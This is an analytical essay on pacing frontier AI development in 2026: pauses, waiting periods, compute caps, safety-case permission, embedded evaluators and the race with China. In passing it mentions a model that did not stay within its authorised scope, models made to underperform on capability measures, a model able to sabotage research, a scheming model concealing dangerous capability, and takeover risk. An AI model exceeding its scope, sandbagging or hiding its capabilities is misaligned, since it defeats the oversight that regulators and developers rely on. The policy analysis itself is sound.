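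The shelved model is better evidence of how far a delay sets a developer back. Reuters reported in September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release. In the following weeks, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next versions appeared. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost one or two months and, by this account, first place for part of that time, but it stayed in the leading group.

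Anthropic's own pauses over the summer had even less visible effect. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. In late September it released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi then considered the best model available.

The two measures that Anthropic announced in November, the 14-day waiting period and the postponed pre-training run, did not follow an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the postponement will last beyond January if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Meanwhile, staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens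 of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so it is moving 2% to 3% of its workforce, probably including people its capability teams would rather keep.

Smaller research projects continue during the postponement, which Amodei acknowledges will recover part of the lost time. The modelled final delay is correspondingly small, at 2 to 3 days for the postponement and a few weeks for the waiting period.

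Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic disclosed a pre-training delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, then raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches infers that investors did not see a six-week delay as harmful, but notes that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The shares had also fallen below their issue price of $83 the week before, so one day's movement is weak evidence either way.

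Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the delay was real, because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will know when pre-training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had simply finished pre-training some models and would have moved to post-training anyway. Others reply that a false claim would be risky, because an employee might expose it and misleading statements in a prospectus have legal consequences. Anthropic probably did move the date, but it would have lost almost nothing by doing so if its chips and researchers had other useful work to do.

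### How much delay a leader can afford

Anthropic's official position is that it can't promise to slow down if other developers don't. In the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

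The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Otherwise, it promises to delay mainly when it has a significant lead. The prospectus is consistent with this. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic rules out unilateral pacing, except for admitting embedded evaluators, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

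RogerDearnaley defends this position with illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If AI turns out well 80% of the time when the careful developer builds it and 60% of the time when a rival does, the chance of a good outcome falls if that developer alone stops. But small steps are much milder than stopping, and the same numbers can justify them.

Suppose the careful developer has an 80% chance of a good outcome if it is first, its rival has a 60% chance, and each is equally likely to be first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 70%. If small steps raise the careful developer's success rate to 85%, they are worthwhile as long as its chance of being first falls by less than 10 percentage points. If they raise it only to 81%, the limit is about 2 points. The case for going ahead alone therefore depends on how much small steps improve safety and how much worse the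 rival is. Developers can easily overestimate how much worse their rivals are, and if each believes it is 20 points safer than the others, each will conclude that it has to stay in front.

Critics believe that a leader has more room to slow down than Anthropic claims. thezvi thinks the US lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially since a Chinese company that caught up would not necessarily push the frontier much further. That argument applies more to the US industry as a whole than to any single company, because if one US developer slows down alone, its US rivals will catch up long before its Chinese ones. If those rivals are about as careful, falling behind them is mostly a commercial loss, and Anthropic's cash and revenue suggest that it could bear a fairly large one.

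Lifland wants a much longer slowdown but sees a similar limit on how far any one company or country can slow down alone. He believes reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so it would probably require international coordination. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would want the US to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

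Much depends on the word "significant" in Anthropic's promise. If it means a lead longer than the seven weeks a model usually stays on top, the promise will rarely apply. If a seven-week lead is enough, Anthropic would have time for one four-week hold and most of a second, or for overlapping tests at all five stops.

The events of 2026 suggest that a leading company can lose one or two months without lasting damage, and the expected delay from overlapping tests is about six weeks over the whole 64-fold example. But those events don't show what happens to a company that slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both had pauses in the summer and delayed important work again in the autumn, so each lost less ground than it would have if the other had kept going.

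## How shared rules change the cost to one developer

A developer that slows down alone loses time and may also be overtaken. If a rule makes all its rivals pause at the same capability level, the developer loses only time. Suppose a leader is seven weeks ahead of a rival, and every developer must stop for four weeks after each doubling of effective compute. The gap shrinks to three weeks while the leader waits, then returns to seven when the rival reaches the same level and waits too.

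A shared rule also removes a reason to cut precautions. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader seven weeks ahead might have time for as little as 35% of a set of precautions that takes 20 weeks. If everyone has to take them in full, the size of the lead no longer affects how many the leader takes. Company policies also depend on what rivals do. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A shared rule would give OpenAI fewer occasions to use that clause.

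Even when everyone waits, the public gets the benefits of better models later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If new treatments depend on the newest models, 20 weeks of shared holds could delay them by as long. Semafor's *View* suggests the loss would be smaller, because today's models could drive years of innovation and growth once there are enough data centres to run them.

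A developer can also still lose ground to rivals outside the rule, which may be foreign or too small for it to cover. A badly designed rule can also change which of the developers it covers are ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore want any such policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious labs and countries (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

### Waiting periods and the size of a step

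The waiting period is one of five principles for US legislation in Amodei's November 2026 essay. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.

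The company could still sell the model during the wait. The AI Futures Project, which has suggested a nine-month version, sees this as an advantage because the public would probably get to know a model before it began helping with the company's own research. The wait would also delay the chance for a model capable of sabotaging that research to do so.

The principle does not define "significantly" with a number, so its effect on small steps depends on how a regulator interprets the word. The calculation below is based on the principle's wording and is not part of Amodei's proposal or Lifland's response. It assumes that "significantly" means at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. The table shows how many of the new models in the 64-fold example, including the last, would have to wait under three versions of the rule.

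| Step ratio r | Compared with the previous model | Every new model waits | Compared with the last model that completed a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Under the first version, a developer that doubles effective compute six times never has to wait. It doesn't need to have tested its models, because the exemption depends only on the size of each step.

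Making every model wait closes this gap but can greatly delay a developer that takes small steps. If people and older models continue the research, the waits overlap, and Lifland estimates that fully automated AI research would be delayed by only about two months. But a developer that trains each model from the previous model's weights or outputs is arguably using that model to improve a future one, and would have to stop until the wait ended. Five waits of 60 to 90 days would then add 43 to 64 weeks at r = 2, compared with 9 to 13 weeks for the single intermediate model at r = 8. On a strict reading, a developer that paused to test a checkpoint might not be allowed to resume training from it.

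The rule in the last column avoids both problems. It counts small increases together until they reach fourfold, as Anthropic's old testing rule did, so splitting a step neither avoids a wait nor adds one. Developers could still use models just under the threshold immediately. To cover those models too, an agency could make the wait proportional to the logarithm of the increase, with 75 days for a fourfold step and about 37 for a doubling. The waits would then total 225 days over the 64-fold scale-up at any step ratio. Either version needs an agreed measure of capability, which a company could try to manipulate by making its models underperform.

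Companies might also dispute what counts as helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge this from records of a model's activity. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions proved too complex or too easy to abuse. Developers taking small steps would want to keep the testing exemption, because they rely on language models to search thousands of transcripts for misbehaviour.

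### Caps on research compute

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think limiting the compute companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking models at capability thresholds. Under one version of this limit in the group's August 2026 proposals, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Safety research can also improve capabilities, so the group assumes the effect would be like leaving 10%.

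Larsen and Dean's illustrative developer uses 64% of its compute for capability research, so cutting that share to 10% would be a 6.4-fold reduction. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in research and training compute would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the slowdown follows a power law, a 6.4-fold cut would make progress about four times slower.

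Slower scaling would make it safer to test a model while training continues. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises by 23% during a four-week test. At a quarter of that speed, it would rise by only 5%, so the newest model would still be close to the tested one when the results arrived.

A cap on research compute does not limit the size of a step, and it could encourage large jumps. If each model is trained separately with twice the compute of the last (r = 2), the intermediate models together take about as much compute as the final run. Under a tight cap, that compute would come out of a small allowance. A regulator could exempt the intermediate models by counting them as safety research, but the developer would then have to publish results from models close to its best, and might pass off ordinary experiments as tests. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*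 proposes a cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. The limit on runs would restrict large jumps directly, much as rolling compute thresholds would.

The form of the cap also affects competition. A cap set as a percentage of each company's compute leaves the largest company with the largest research budget. A cap set at the same absolute amount for every company would remove much of that advantage, so market leaders have more reason to oppose it.

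In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers limits on inputs such as compute "fairly easy to game". For example, a company could have an outside firm generate training data or run reinforcement learning tasks on its models, count this as serving a customer, and get the results back. It could also train on records of what real customers did. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and would give auditors enough access to check. The requirement to publish safety research also discourages gaming, because a company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for it alone and have to share the results with its competitors.

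Another weakness of a constant percentage, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that it adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research, and a waiting period has a larger effect then.

### Permission that depends on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes how safety cases could control the pace of development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to show convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns.

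Amodei's November principles include parts of such a system. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either. Without outside oversight, the public may not know whether a company has resumed training, as happened with OpenAI's September pause.

This design can reward safety more precisely than a fixed delay. A company with a strong case may continue, while one that has caught its model misbehaving has to solve the problem, not just wait. A company would therefore have a reason to choose a slower architecture that is easier to monitor. Small steps might help it make its case, because evidence from a model with half the effective compute is more relevant than evidence from one with a sixty-fourth. But the company would need six cases at r = 2, compared with two at r = 8, and outside review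 of each could take weeks.

In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run version of this approach ideal, but said it would take more time to prepare. In the group's example, the government would limit each company to an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1% per month. With three companies over 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%, close to the 40% the group assumed was achievable while staying ahead of China. The group called the limit enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

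Westover objects that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and might officially approve dangerous work. They could also favour some companies over others, which is harder to do with a limit on compute. The rule might discourage useful tests, since a company would be reluctant to run an experiment in which its model might misbehave.

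Another objection is that the system may intervene too late. Small steps partly address this by keeping the next model close to one that auditors have already examined, but an adversary could still steal a company's algorithms even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. Westover therefore prefers immediate stopgaps, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on research compute at zero or 10% of spending at the end of 2026, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

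The Institute for Progress proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the dangerous research to safety work or to spreading the use of existing models. This avoids most of the cost if the danger never appears, but it depends on regulators recognising in time that the research has crossed the threshold, which a scheming model might conceal.

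### Competition law and new legislation

Developers may not be able to agree on these rules among themselves. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or delay products. A promise by all the leading companies to train smaller models could look like such an agreement, even if their reason was safety. A law that imposed the same limit on each company would make a private agreement unnecessary.

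The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require slower development with almost no preparation. A commenter on the project's blog disagrees, arguing that nobody has ever used the existing statutes to slow a technology, that a new regulation would routinely take 12 to 24 months, and that a single judge could then suspend it. This is one reader's legal opinion, but a delay that long would be serious because, at 15-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise 15- to 225-fold before the rule took effect.

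Congress is considering less demanding rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. None of these duties would limit the size or speed of a step. As of September, the bill was awaiting a committee hearing, which its sponsor hoped to get in November. The wider package would also override for three years some state laws on how companies build AI. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

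### Verification by embedded evaluators

A company will only accept a shared limit if it is reasonably confident that its rivals are obeying it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that any pause would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

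In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to solve the verification problem. A team from an outside organisation such as METR would have ongoing access to a company, like an employee's, and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and it has since begun working with them.

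Inspectors would have the easiest job under a compute cap, where they could compare records of what the chips were doing with the permitted shares. Under a waiting period, they would also have to judge what each model was working on, and under a safety-case system, whether it was safe. If a developer was scaling in small steps, inspectors could check that it had not trained past a stop before the results arrived, which outsiders can't tell from a release date.

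Companies have a reason to restrict auditors' access because they have trade secrets to protect. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, because the evaluator can erase their memory afterwards. It thinks embedded auditors would be enough for a national rule, but an international rule would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips. A government has more ways than a company to hide a data centre.

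### Whether a national rule is enough

The dispute over China is largely about how much time developers need. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. His November essay concentrates on domestic law, and Lifland takes this to imply that a slowdown in the US alone could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks many years are needed and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown.

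Small steps would require much less time than either of them wants. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six to seven months behind US ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from US work. Five four-week holds would use up 20 weeks of the US lead, even if China continued at its present speed. A US-wide rule could therefore include holds that would erase a single company's seven-week lead. Five twelve-week holds would take 60 weeks, about twice the present gap.

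China might also slow down if it had fewer new US models to learn from. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate without an agreement, though some slowdowns would shrink its lead. Both conclusions depend on how much Chinese developers gain from imitating US models, and there is little evidence on this.

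Even a sufficient lead may not persuade politicians. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the US was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no lead will feel large enough as long as people treat China's electricity supply, data or number of engineers as signs that it is about to overtake the US. Leicht is more optimistic that Congress or the president might soon act without a deal, but he warns that they may ban new models or shut down a lab if nobody has prepared a workable rule.

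The first official reactions to Amodei's September proposal were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

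By November, Amodei had welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that its Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to embedded evaluators. These measures could help governments build the trust and expertise that a shared limit would require, but neither limits training. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, though more hopeful about the former. It also notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments would have leverage because frontier AI depends on one very specific chip supply chain.

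### The case that slower steps speed up useful progress

Some supporters of rapid progress also favour pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea in a subtitle: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht argues that if AI advances faster than governments can cope with, they may respond with a crackdown close to nationalisation, which would delay useful products far more than a moderate speed limit. Slower progress also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the next model.

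OpenAI might have lost less time overall if small steps had revealed earlier the problems behind its unplanned stops in 2026. Five four-week holds would save time only if they prevented more than 20 weeks of such stops. Overlapping tests, with an expected delay of six weeks, could save time by preventing a single two-month stop.
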